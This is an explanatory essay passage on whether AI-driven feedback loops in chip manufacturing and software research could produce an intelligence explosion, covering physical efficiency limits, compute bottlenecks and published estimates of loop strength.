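New manufacturing processes take longer. In 2006, ASML delivered the first prototype machines for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips. Chip makers didn't begin using the technique in volume production until 2019. AI might have shortened that 13-year wait by suggesting better light sources or mirrors, but engineers would still have needed to build and test them.

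The usual measure for the chip production loop is how long a factory takes to build. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Manufacturers can increase the supply of AI chips sooner by switching existing factories from other products, but only until those factories are full.

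Robots could build factories faster than people do, and a larger robot workforce could build more of them at once. Nobody has measured how much faster, so current building times are a poor guide to how fast a fully automated economy could build. Given current building times, though, an explosion in the next few years would have to begin with the software loop.

### How much room physics leaves

A chip that needs less energy for each operation can do more work with the same power supply and cooling. Ordinary computing erases information, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, which is released as heat. This physical minimum is called Landauer's limit.

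Nvidia's GB300 draws about 1,400 watts and performs about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak:

1,400 / (2.5 × 10^15) = 5.6 × 10^-13 joules per operation

This is enough energy to erase about 200 million bits at Landauer's limit. A conventional circuit for one such operation contains roughly 1,000 logic gates. If each gate erases one bit, energy efficiency could in theory improve about 200,000-fold.

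Conventional transistors could not get that far. They need extra energy to switch quickly and reliably, and each signal also has to charge the wire that carries it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) accounts for both and estimates, with wide uncertainty, that efficiency could rise about 200-fold above the processors of that time, or just under eight doublings. At 40 percent a year, this would take about 16 years. An accelerating chip loop would reach that limit before improving efficiency a thousandfold, unless engineers replaced the conventional transistor.

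Brains show that more efficient hardware is possible, though perhaps only for the kind of computing they do. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs about 28 times as many operations per joule as the GB300. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a competitive processor with them.

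Building more chips can add computing power even after individual chips stop improving. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's average electricity use. No economy could use all of it for computing, but the amount available explains why Forethought's estimates of the total room for growth are so large.

### Whether software can accelerate on fixed hardware

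The software loop has the shortest cycle, but AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

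Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at the start, and compute then stays fixed. The table shows how much research effort increases, counting both inputs together:

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity of 2 (easy to replace compute) | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 (hard to replace compute) |
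|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort, which would rule out a large software explosion.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was about 2.6 in their simpler model and about zero in a model where researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest current AI models, so that each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The same data are compatible with easy substitution or almost none, depending on the model used.

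Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the second model. Cunningham and colleagues report them as finding that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If much of a new method's benefit appears only in large models, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will discover and use fewer such methods.

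Davidson expects compute to be less of an obstacle and gives several replies. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. Experiments also had to keep getting larger because the largest models kept growing, and on fixed hardware those models would stop growing in physical compute. This last reply seems strong against the second model, but it does not address discoveries that require a larger scale than the fixed hardware allows.

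*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimated what would happen once AI fully automated AI research. It gave about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. This is much slower than the near-instant growth in some of the older equations, partly because Davidson and Houlden assumed that software has limits and allowed for the possibility that returns to research are too low to sustain acceleration.

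#### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it already operates, with AI helping human researchers. They used three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. Doubling research effort therefore eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, by about 4.5 points.
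- To keep the loop going without outside help, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again. That works out at about 15 percent per point, continuously compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic offered in early 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this estimate too high, because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit and because their labour is only part of research.

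The result is a loop strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1. It depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The next table recalculates the loop strength for four of these rates. Its last column assumes a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that tests AI systems.

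| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength with fourfold productivity | Strength with twofold productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. The tenfold estimate covers every stage of training, while the lower estimates mainly cover the first, so research effort may need a broader definition too. All the rows assume that research effort grew threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the table assumes, and the loop is weaker.

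The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Early coding assistants saved researchers little time, so the latest few points were probably worth more than the first few. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows software progress on fixed hardware. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that AI agents had contributed little. METR estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, which comes to roughly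 5,600 hours in total.

A run in this contest takes only minutes, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to be the main reason. The agents in METR's own tests also started from code that people had already optimized heavily, which made further gains hard to find. Both results are limited evidence about research on large models, where each experiment uses far more compute but people have tried fewer of the possible improvements. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which companies would give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

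Even a loop that passes 1 might later fall back below it. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less useful for inventing new kinds of models. They consider temporary growth spurts of this kind likely.

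A loop below 1 still adds to progress from other sources. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", similar to the one for epidemics, to separate rapid progress from self-amplifying progress. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the feedback sustains itself. Better chips can have a similar effect. With a loop strength of 0.56, a 1 percent increase in training compute leads to a 0.56 percent improvement in algorithms, then a further 0.31 percent, and so on:

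1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + … = about 2.3 percent

At this strength, the software loop would more than double the eventual contribution of better chips to effective compute, but growth would still slow without new chips, larger budgets or more researchers.
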